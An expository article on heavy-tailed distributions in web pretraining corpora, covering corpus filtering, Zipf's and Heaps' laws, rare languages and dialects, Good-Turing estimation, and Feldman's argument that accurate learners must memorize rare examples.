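# Long-tail distributions in web-scale training corpora and their effects on training and evaluation

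## Web corpora and heavy-tailed distributions

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase of training on a corpus, or collection of text documents. For current models, the corpus contains trillions of words, most of them from public web pages. A few words, names, phrases and whole pages recur in it millions of times, while a great many occur once or a handful of times. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its rare items, each negligible alone, together make up a share too large to ignore. The few most frequent items are called the head, and the many rare ones the tail.

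### From web page to token

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and releases them in periodic snapshots. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) turned 96 of these snapshots into the FineWeb corpus and tested their choices by training small models on competing versions of the data. Nearly every developer follows some version of the steps they describe.

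The first step is to extract the text, because a snapshot stores each page's raw code. A program separates the article from the menus, headers and cookie notices around it. Common Crawl also supplies extracted text, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in it, and models trained on text the team extracted itself scored better. Next, a small classifier estimates each page's language; for FineWeb, a page needed a score of at least 0.65 for English. Blocklists then remove adult sites, and simple rules remove pages with flaws such as too much internal repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps. The team then removed copies within each snapshot separately (deduplication), which left 20 trillion tokens, and a last round of filters reduced the total to 15 trillion.

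Filtering and deduplication remove most documents collected from the web. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion left after filtering. Two-thirds of those were exact copies, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies and repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the starting number. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed exact copies before filtering, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The methods have changed little since. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists the same operations for crawls up to October 2025 and keeps English and Chinese text.

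Filtering also changes which things are rare. One common rule discards pages where fewer than 80% of the characters are letters. This catches garbled text but also deletes pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues dropped five such rules, loosened three more, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules entirely. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the standard thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion. Some of the extra documents were junk, and a second filter, a model that scores writing quality, reduced the total to 23.2 billion. Still, the tail of a finished corpus can differ a good deal from the tail of the web, because filters may remove rare technical material before anyone counts it.

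The last step is tokenization, which splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Common words usually get their own token, while the tokenizer breaks an unusual surname into several pieces that also appear in other words. This way, the model doesn't have to handle millions of rare symbols. Rare content is still rare after tokenization, since a surname may occur only once even if its pieces are common.

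### What pretraining minimizes

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is 0.69 on a next token to which the model gave a probability of one half, and 6.9 on one to which it gave a probability of one thousandth. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss on the corpus. Each occurrence of a token has the same weight in this average, so a sentence that appears a million times in the corpus counts a million times as much as one that appears once, regardless of how useful either is to a reader. Developers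 usually report the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on.

The scale of a training run depends on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the computation, which grows roughly with the product of the first two. The smaller *Olmo 3* model has 7 billion parameters and trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in this stage, or about 850 tokens per parameter. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as these quantities grow. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) gives a simplified form for when data is the only limit on performance, $L(D) \approx E + A D^{-\gamma}$. Here $D$ is the number of tokens, $A$ is a constant, and $E$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove.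 He quotes an early estimate by Kaplan and colleagues of about 0.095 for $\gamma$. At that value, training on ten times as much data reduces the loss above $E$ by only about 20%. The corresponding exponent for parameters was 0.076. Later experiments have produced widely different exponents, and the simplified form ignores interactions among data, parameters and computation. Several theorists attribute its power-law shape to the heavy-tailed distributions found in language.

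### Power laws and Zipf's law

Many quantities, such as human height, have a typical size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The largest American town, however, has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest, so an average town size is not a useful idea. The number of times each word occurs in a corpus also has no typical value.

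The standard model for such quantities is the power law. If $p(x)$ is the share of items that occur $x$ times, a power law has

$$p(x) = C x^{-b}$$

for some constant exponent $b$, so that doubling the count always divides the share of items by the same factor, $2^b$. The other way to look at the same data is to sort items from most to least frequent and plot frequency against rank. Zipf's law states that the item of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $r^{-a}$, where $a$ is the Zipf exponent. With $a = 1$, the second item is half as frequent as the first and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent.

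*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives the relation between the Zipf exponent $a$ and the count exponent $b$. The rank of an item with count $x$ is the number of items with a count of $x$ or more. Summing the power law from $x$ upward shows that this number is proportional to $x^{1-b}$, and solving for $x$ gives $a = 1/(b-1)$, so a count exponent of 2 corresponds to a Zipf exponent of 1. Statisticians who study counts usually use "tail" for the largest values, which for words are the counts of the most frequent words, in the head of the distribution. Here "tail" always means the rare items.

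*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (Altmann, 2024) shows that Zipf's law with exponent 1 describes single books, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *War and Peace*, remarkably well for a formula with no exponent to fit. It fails for very large collections. In a corpus of millions of books, word frequencies fall as $1/r$, where $r$ is a word's frequency rank, through a core vocabulary and then more steeply, so a formula with two exponents and a break between them fits better. Some such steepening is necessary because the sum of $1/r$ grows without limit as ranks are added, and the probabilities must add up to one.

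Web text also has a long tail. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, counted the words in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. It contains 8.7 billion words in total and 31.2 million distinct words, counting every misspelling and scrap of code as a word. Of the distinct words, 2.4 million occur ten times or more, and only 73 appear in more than half of the documents.

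### Testing for a power law

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so for a century researchers have plotted their data this way, looked for a straight line, and measured its slope with a ruler or a regression. The measured slope can be wrong. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5, fitted a line to the logarithmic histogram, and got 2.26. Data can also look straight without following a power law. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives the example of links among blogs, where a straight line on logarithmic axes explains about 90% of the variation, but a lognormal curve fits far better, with a log-likelihood more than 1,200 units higher. A gap of ten units would already mean that the data are 22,000 times as probable under the better curve.

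A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent random factors multiply, as when a city grows by a random percentage each year. A lognormal density is a parabola on logarithmic axes, but if the distribution is wide enough, the part covered by the data curves so slightly that it looks straight.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out the three-step procedure that has become the usual reference.

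1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the value under which the observed data are most probable. Real data seldom follow a power law all the way down, so the method also estimates a minimum count $x_{\min}$ above which the law applies. For continuous quantities the estimate is $\hat{b} = 1 + n\,[\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})]^{-1}$, summed over the $n$ values at or above the minimum; whole-number counts need a slightly different formula. On Newman's artificial data the continuous version recovers 2.500.
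2. Check whether the fit is plausible. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted law, refit each one, and see how often they stray further from their own best fit than the real data do. If that happens in 10% of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the lognormal and the exponential, by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the data. The comparison can end in a draw, and often does.

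Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets previously claimed to follow power laws, and 17 passed the second step. Two of the failures came from the web: the number of links to each site in a 1997 crawl of about 200 million pages, and the number of visits that sites received from America Online users in a day. Both were heavy-tailed, but a power law with an added cut-off at large values fitted them better. They judged the power law truly convincing only for word counts in *Moby Dick*, which had a count exponent of 1.95 and so a Zipf exponent of about 1.05.

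That verdict needs two qualifications. First, they also report that a lognormal could not be ruled out for any data set except the sizes of web downloads, and *Powerlaw* (2013), a paper on software for these tests, finds that a lognormal fits word frequencies about equally well. Second, and more important for the study of rare items, the fitted law for *Moby Dick* applies only to words that occur at least 7 times. About 3,000 of the novel's 18,855 distinct words meet that minimum, so the test does not cover the remaining 84%, which make up the tail.

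Larger samples do not settle whether text follows a power law, since with enough data even a trivial departure from a simple formula becomes statistically significant, as Altmann points out. The standard tests also assume that word counts are independent draws, but words come in bursts. A manual about programming libraries repeats "library" on every page, and when Sharoff capped how much any one document could add to a word's total, the count of "library" in a crawl of British sites fell from 375,084 to 277,385. The safest reading is that "heavy-tailed" is well established for text and "power law" is a convenient approximation. An argument that needs only a heavy tail is therefore better supported than one that needs an exact exponent, especially when it extrapolates to unobserved items.

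Heavy tails also differ from class imbalance. A data set is imbalanced when some categories have many more examples than others, such as a collection of medical scans in which one in a hundred shows a tumour. The list of categories is usually short and known in advance, and the usual remedy is to give the small ones more weight. Corpus builders do this with broad types of text. The *Olmo 3* team, for example, repeated their 137 billion tokens of code until code supplied 409 billion tokens of the mixture. This works because every broad type has plenty of examples. It doesn't help with a tail of millions of items, many of which occur once or not at all, because missing examples can't be given more weight.

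### A million items

One million random draws from one million items that follow Zipf's law with exponent 1 illustrate the size of the tail. On each draw, the probability of getting the item at rank $r$ is $1/r$ divided by about 14.39, the sum of $1/r$ over all million ranks.

| Rank | Expected count in one million draws | Probability held by this rank and all above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,500 | 7% |
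| 100 | 695 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 69 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 68% |
| 69,500 | 1 | 81.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 100% |

The top 100 items hold about 36% of the probability, compared with 0.01% if all items were equally likely, and the top 1,000 hold about 52%. The roughly 930,500 items beyond rank 69,500 each have an expected count below one, but together they hold about 18.5% of the probability, and about 158,000 of them still appear in the sample. Doubling the sample to two million draws moves this boundary to about rank 139,000 and leaves 13.7% of the probability beyond it. The last item reaches an expected count of one only after more than 14 million draws.

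The same list illustrates Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct items grows with sample size. In its usual form, the number of distinct words in a text of $n$ words is proportional to $n^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1, so new words keep appearing, but at a falling rate. Altmann finds that $\beta = 0.78$ describes English texts from short novels up to the whole of Wikipedia, so a text ten times as long has about six times the vocabulary. Vocabulary is still growing in collections of more than 100 billion words.

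Heaps' law follows from Zipf's. In theory, for an infinite list with a Zipf exponent above 1, $\beta = 1/a$. Measured values often differ. Dębowski notes that novel-sized texts tend to give $a \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 0.8$. Finite size accounts for much of the gap. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) showed that this relation holds only in the limit of infinite systems and that in finite ones $\beta$ changes with the size of the system. $\beta$ also changes in the million-item example. The first 100,000 draws produce about 37,000 distinct items, a million draws about 217,000, and ten million about 763,000. Between the first two figures the effective $\beta$ is 0.76, close to the value for real text, although the Zipf exponent is exactly 1. Between the last two it drops to 0.55, because fewer items remain undrawn.

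No real corpus matches this list exactly. Word frequencies fall more steeply beyond the core vocabulary, so the far tail of words is thinner than in the example, and facts, names or images may not follow the same curve as words. The proportions are still a fair guide to the difficulty. A learner sees most of the million items once or never, which raises the question of what it can learn about them. Meanwhile, about 783,000 of the million draws repeat an earlier item. Entire pages also repeat on the web, which raises a second question of how much a model gains from another copy.

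## Which items are rare on the web

An item can be a word, a website, a language or a fact. Each has its own distribution, so one page can be in the head of one and the tail of another. A Finnish Wikipedia article on a village church comes from one of the largest sites on the web, but it is in a language that English corpora leave out and may describe something that no other page mentions.

### Words and word sequences

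Even the number of distinct words depends on the counting rules. Sharoff counted 31.2 million in OpenWebText, leaving out punctuation and numbers. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, counted tokens of every kind in ten corpora and estimated 88.6 million unique ones in their copy of OpenWebText. To save memory, their program stored a short code for each token in a table of limited size. For The Stack, a collection of program code, the estimate was 4,294,966,820, which is 476 below $2^{32}$. The table had therefore probably filled up, and the true figure is higher.

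Many of the rarest words in an English corpus are ordinary words from other languages. Elazar and colleagues randomly sampled 25 of the rarest tokens in OpenWebText and found words from 12 other languages, including Korean, Urdu and Latvian. They also found words written in decorative Unicode letters. These words are rare only in that form, because a computer treats decorative letters as different characters from the usual alphabet.

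Sequences of words have an even longer tail than single words, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every added word. The most common sequences are mostly junk text. In C4, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl, ten question marks in a row occur 9 million times, and a stock phrase from blog templates is also among the most common ten-token sequences.

### Sites

A site here means an internet domain, such as www.nytimes.com. Elazar and colleagues counted the documents and tokens from each domain in the corpora that record web addresses. The table gives their results for C4, for the English part of its multilingual successor mC4, and for LAION-2B-en, a set of 2.3 billion image captions.

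| Corpus | Sites | Tokens from the median site | Tokens from a site at the 99th percentile | Largest site's share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.7 million | 964 | 137,117 | under 0.05% (www.nytimes.com) |
| mC4, English | 62.2 million | 1,448 | 477,951 | over 5% (google.com) |
| LAION-2B-en | 1.5 million | 11 | 892 | almost 6% (cdn.shopify.com) |

Most sites contribute little text. C4 averages about 9,800 tokens per site, ten times the median, and the quartiles imply that the smaller half of its sites hold at most about 3% of its tokens. The largest site's share varies more than a hundredfold between corpora.

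Some of that variation comes from the crawler. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) built ClueWeb22 from 10 billion pages in a commercial search engine's index, favouring pages likely to satisfy someone searching, and compared it with two Common Crawl snapshots. The top twenty sites supplied 13.3% of ClueWeb22 but only about 2.5% of each snapshot. Common Crawl caps the number of addresses it takes from any one site, and many large sites limit how often its crawler may visit, so the largest sites make up a much smaller share of its snapshots than of the web people search.

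The two snapshots, from July and August 2022, had only 104 million pages in common, about 4% of the smaller snapshot. But they shared 31.5 million sites, or 85% of those in the July snapshot. Each snapshot is thus a sparse sample of pages from a fairly stable list of sites, and a page that appears in only one of them may be rare only by chance.

Overwijk and colleagues sorted the web into four groups by expected clicks and deliberately excluded the lowest, the "super tail", which contains most of the pages that crawlers discover. The super-tail pages they inspected were of poor quality, and a sample large enough to capture the useful ones would have made the corpus too big to distribute. Even among the popular pages they kept, about three-quarters of links to other sites, excluding those in headers and footers, led to pages outside the corpus.

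Some text is rare in crawls even though libraries and archives have plenty of it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including old newspapers, court documents and scientific papers. When Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, fewer than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. One reason is file format. Crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages, so they often get the abstract of a paper, while Langlais and colleagues collected large sets of PDFs.

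### Languages and topics

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), the multilingual companion to FineWeb, provides the most detailed count of languages. Its corpus contains 5 billion documents, drawn from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that failed FineWeb's test for English. It has 1,868 language-script pairs, with Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters, for example, counted separately. Only 203 pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. Most of the world's 7,000 or more languages do not appear.

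Web text in small languages also has little variety. For 1,320 of the pairs, or 70%, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a corpus would learn the language mainly from scripture and encyclopedia entries, with little conversation, news or fiction. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of online text and to language-recognition software, which was often trained on only the Bible for a small language. The second explanation is probably incomplete, because *ConLID* (2025), a study of such software, found that many languages with only biblical training text were still recognized fairly well in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

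Language identification software also limits how many languages anyone can find. The identifier used for FineWeb2 has about 1,880 labels, against 176 for the one used for FineWeb. If a language has no label, its pages are assigned to another language or discarded. Overwijk and colleagues used a third tool and found 207 languages in ClueWeb22, with the top twenty covering 95% of pages.

The shape of the topic distribution depends on how finely topics are divided. Sharoff used a program to sort OpenWebText into 100 topics, and the largest, on police, courts and crime, accounted for 8.6% of the corpus. The classifier for ClueWeb22 uses 100,000 topics, and the twenty largest, led by health, cover 12.7% of pages. Overwijk and colleagues warn that their list of topics came from the western internet and reflects its interests, so a subject that matters elsewhere may not have a category.

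### Entities, facts and visual concepts

Named entities, such as people, places and companies, can be anywhere in the distribution. In OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users shared, "trump" ranks 144th on Sharoff's list, ahead of "since" and "between". CC-3M, a set of 3 million captioned images, had all proper nouns removed from its captions, so the names of even famous people and places have a count of zero there.

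Facts are harder to count because they have no fixed wording. A researcher has to decide which sentences express the fact and, if several people share a name, which of them a page is about. Elazar and colleagues' search tool can count the documents that contain a given name, or two names together, but these counts miss paraphrases and include pages that mention both names for some other reason. Facts also have no equivalent of a word list, so researchers have to choose in advance which ones to look for.

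The same is true of things in pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of image models, including objects, animals, scenes and activities, and searched for them in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They reduced the words in the captions to their dictionary forms and searched for each concept's name, then used an image-tagging model to find pictures that showed the concept. A pair counted only if both the caption and the picture matched.

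Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the data sets. The 290 rarest included eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The data sets mostly lacked the same concepts, despite large differences in size and filtering, and the correlation between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. These shared gaps are therefore more likely to come from the web itself than from any one team's choices.

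These figures cover only concepts taken from existing tests, so the full tail is presumably longer. A concept can also be common in the pictures and still get a low count, because captions are unreliable. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the data set, Udandarao and colleagues found no concept that appeared in both the picture and its caption.

### Rare strings, rare ideas and spam

Suppose a fact about a Finnish town appears on three English pages and a thousand Finnish ones. The fact is deep in the tail of an English corpus because the language filter has removed almost every page that states it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English filter kept only 28.2% of the tokens in a crawl. The fact is fairly common in a multilingual corpus, but a search for the English sentence still finds only three pages. Whether the Finnish pages help a model answer in English depends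 on how well it transfers knowledge between languages, which can't be measured by counting.

A similar error occurs within one language when a caption uses a rare word for a common idea. A caption search for "dog" misses a caption that says only "beagle". The tagging model used by Udandarao and colleagues reduces this problem for images because it uses descriptions of each concept and can allow for synonyms. Simple word counts tend to make ideas with many names look rarer than they are.

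Spam is rare in the sense that each page is a unique document, though its content is worthless or nearly identical to that of thousands of others. Elazar and colleagues found large groups of pages in C4 that shuffled the same keywords, probably to attract search engines, and others from a phone-lookup site that differed mainly in the phone number. Spam can also make a rare word look common. In the crawl of British sites that Sharoff analysed, the count for "nigritude" was inflated by a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine".

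A corpus builder who keeps everything rare will keep a lot of junk. In FineWeb2's French data, pages with no near-copies failed the quality rules more often than the average page did. Junk is the main reason for filtering the tail, but filters can also remove rare material that someone would want.

### False positives in small languages

Even a very accurate language identifier can fill a small language's corpus with mislabeled documents. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an example from earlier work by Caswell and colleagues. A crawl has 100 billion documents, of which 10,000 are in the small language. An identifier that catches 99% of them finds 9,900. If it also gives that label to 0.01% of the other documents, it adds 10 million mislabeled ones. Fewer than one in a thousand documents in the resulting corpus is in the small language, although the same identifier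 could have 99% precision on a test with equal amounts of each language.

Related languages cause many of these errors. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases, gives the sentence "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Other errors come from emoji, badly converted PDFs and chance resemblances between unrelated languages.

In FineWeb2, documents wrongly identified as being in a small language sometimes made up more than 90% of that language's data. To find them, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in one language and uncommon in others, then measured the share of documents that contained none of the listed words. This share was above 10% for about a third of some 1,900 languages. For those languages, they removed the documents without any listed word unless the web address pointed to the language. In manual checks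 of three small languages, precision rose by up to almost 30%.

Better language identifiers reduce false positives but still leave many at web scale. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of roughly 0.002% on its largest test, about a quarter lower than that of the widely used fastText. At that rate, 100 billion documents would still produce about 2 million false positives for a language.

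Language identification errors also remove genuine text from the tail. *ConLID* found that most errors label text as a larger language than its own. Its identifier mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, spoken in Ecuador, for 15 different languages. A published document count for a small language can therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to know which without a manual check.

### What quality filters remove

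Quality filters range from simple rules to classifiers that score how closely a page resembles examples of good writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites studies in which filters systematically excluded particular communities and subjects. In one, filters that used Wikipedia and OpenWebText as the examples favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

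The most thorough recent audit concerns African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over 12 corpora. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAL in most of them, and only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages. C4 exists in versions with and without its block list of offensive words, so the effect of that single filter can be measured. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAL. A separate program that detects grammatical features of AAL, such as the "be" in "he be driving", found every feature less often after filtering.

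Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters on web pages that the classifier had labelled, with high confidence, as either AAL or mainstream white English. Thirteen gave the pages labelled AAL lower scores on average, but the experiment does not show how much of the penalty is for the dialect itself. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of AAL in only 23% to 31% of the texts labelled AAL with equally high confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should remove.

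In a further test on material from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored conversation transcripts above both song lyrics and tweets, so the filters do not reject all informal language alike. But few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's share more than filtering does.

The case for filters is that they produce better models, at least on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without each processing step in nine languages, and filtering noticeably improved the scores in all nine. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) also found reliable gains from classifier-based filters, and attributed them more to removing bad text than to how closely the remaining text matched the filter's standard for good writing. The need for strict filtering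 is less clear. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* concluded from experiments that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data.

Benchmark gains are also poor evidence about the tail. Deas and colleagues note that common benchmarks contain little or no African American Language (AAL), so a developer who chooses filters by benchmark score would not notice if a filter removed it. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, but its makers found suitable tests for only 14 of the languages they considered. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, training on text that the filter rated highly did not speed up learning on text that it rated poorly, so better scores elsewhere may not carry over to a dialect or niche subject that the filter rejects.

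Developers can limit the damage by setting the mix of training data themselves. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token corpus by topic and format, adjusted the share of each category, and applied a quality filter. The combination improved benchmark results. Sorting also lets developers see which subjects a filter has reduced and restore them, but it can protect only the categories on the list, and there may be no category for a rare dialect or an obscure fact.

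## Items seen once: missing mass, memorization and invented facts

Even after careful filtering, many items in a corpus occur exactly once, and many more that exist in the world do not occur in it at all. An item that appears exactly once in a sample is a singleton. The missing mass is the total probability of the items that do not appear in the sample, which is the chance that the next draw will be something new. We cannot observe the missing mass directly, but the share of the sample made up of singletons is a good estimate of it. Singletons are also central to an argument that accurate models must memorize odd examples, and to a proof that some language models must make up facts.

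### Estimating what a sample has missed

The estimate is Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, so statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose that item $i$ has probability $p_i$ and that the sample consists of $n$ independent draws. The item is a singleton if one draw hits it and the other $n-1$ miss it, and the hit can come at any of $n$ positions. Adding this up over all items gives the expected number of singletons, $N_1$:

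$$E[N_1] = \sum_i n\,p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Dividing by the number of draws gives their expected share of the sample:

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The factor $(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ is the probability that $n-1$ draws all miss item $i$. The right-hand side is therefore exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws, which one more draw barely changes when the sample is large. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting to repeated data, gives the same identity and notes that the share of singletons after a single draw is one for any distribution. The derivation doesn't depend on the distribution's shape, so the estimate works whether or not text follows a power law.

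We can also see this without algebra. If we remove one draw from the sample at random, the remaining draws include the same item unless it was a singleton. The share of draws that are singletons is therefore the share that would have been new if they had come last.

In the earlier example of a million draws from a million items, about 150,000 of the 217,000 distinct items in the sample are singletons. Singletons make up 15% of the draws, so the estimated missing mass is 15%. The true missing mass, which is the total probability of the 783,000 items that never came up, is also 15%. In samples of this size, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05 percentage points. The missing mass falls slowly as the sample grows, from about 31% after 100,000 draws to 2.6% after ten million.

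The number of unseen items is much harder to estimate than their total probability, because a sample contains little evidence to distinguish a given number of very rare items from twice as many that are half as likely. A standard formula estimates the total number of items by adding $N_1^2/(2N_2)$ to the number of distinct items seen, where $N_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly corrected form of it. In the example, $N_2$ is about 32,400 and the formula gives 564,000 items, while the true total is a million.

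Web text violates the assumptions in ways that can make the estimate of missing mass too high or too low. If a program counts two paraphrases of one fact as two items, it finds too many singletons and overestimates the missing mass, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* acknowledges about its own curves. When a hundred sites republish the same obituary, a date that one person wrote down once has a count of a hundred, and the estimate comes out too low. A singleton rate for a real corpus therefore means little without a rule for what counts as the same item and an account of how copies were handled.

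### Feldman's argument for memorization

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) tries to explain why the most accurate classifiers, which are models that assign labels to examples, fit even outliers and mislabeled examples. Textbooks call this overfitting and recommend preventing it. Neural networks typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even on tasks where they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Since every large data set contains outliers and mislabeled examples, the networks must be fitting those too.

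Feldman defined label memorization by comparing two training runs. For training example $i$, with label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{label } y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{label } y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

where each term is the probability that the trained model gives example $i$ the label $y_i$. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training set. The average value over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, so a large gap is itself a sign of label memorization. This is a different matter from verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces a passage of training text word for word, usually one that occurs many times.

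Feldman treats every label as covering a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures labelled "bird", for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman also assumes that the frequencies of these subpopulations are heavy-tailed and that the learner doesn't know them in advance. The evidence for the heavy tail comes from data sets that people have annotated in more detail, including some with more than 10,000 narrow categories.

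The argument also assumes that the learner is poor at labelling a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member. Under these assumptions, a data set of $n$ examples will contain many subpopulations with a single example each. Some have a true frequency of about $1/n$, and learning the label of that one example improves accuracy on future examples of the same kind. Others are so rare that the learner will probably never meet them again, or the example may just be an error. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it can't avoid memorizing the useless singletons without also losing the useful ones.

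In the million-item example, the 150,000 singletons together cover 6.5% of future draws. About 15,000 of them come from the top 69,500 ranks, and learning their labels would cover 2.6% of future draws. About 44,000 come from the rarer half of the list, and learning their labels would cover only 0.4%. An item in the first group covers on average about 17 times as many future draws as one in the second, but all the items in both groups have a count of one.

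Feldman's theorem turns this into a bound. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of an item picked at random from the whole list. The expected error of any learning algorithm is at least

$$\mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot E[\text{singletons that the model gets wrong}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the average true frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once. In Feldman's own example, with 50,000 items following Zipf's law and 50,000 draws, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and 17% of the draws are singletons. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess is right a tenth of the time. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because of items it has not seen, and one that fits no singletons adds about 7 percentage points.

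The bound depends on having enough items with frequencies near $1/n$, which a heavy tail provides. If every item were much more common or much rarer than that, $\tau_1$ would be negligible and memorizing singletons would gain almost nothing. The argument therefore doesn't need an exact power law, only substantial total probability in that range.

Feldman extends the result to data with wrong labels. As long as the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any alternative, memorizing it is still the best policy, though the benefit shrinks as that margin narrows. But when a mislabeled example belongs to a well-populated group, the learner can work out the right label from the other examples, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

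Differentially private training provides some indirect evidence, because it limits how much any single example can affect the model and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The drop is larger on the more varied data, as the theory predicts. But private training also adds random noise, which can make common patterns harder to learn, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the lack of memorization.

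### Testing the argument on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for memorized examples that help the model. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn and seeing what changes. Because training is random, each comparison would need many repetitions, so a data set of 50,000 examples would require millions of training runs.

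They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that every example was in some subsets and absent from others. They did this 2,000 times for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 times each for the smaller image sets CIFAR-100 and MNIST. To estimate how far the models had memorized an example, they compared accuracy on it between the runs that included it and the runs that did not. They also used these runs to measure the influence of each training example on each test example, by checking whether including the training picture made the models more likely to get the test picture right.

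On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing equally many examples at random. Memorized examples therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than average ones, even though the group included outliers and mislabeled pictures. The group is broader than examples that appear only once, because an example with one close relative in the data could also score about 0.3, as the relative would be missing from 30% of the subsets used to estimate the score.

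If the theory is right, the model should get some test pictures right largely because it memorized one training picture. To test this more directly, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test pictures with the same label in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, which included 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test pictures, only one training picture had an influence that large. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike in some obvious way.

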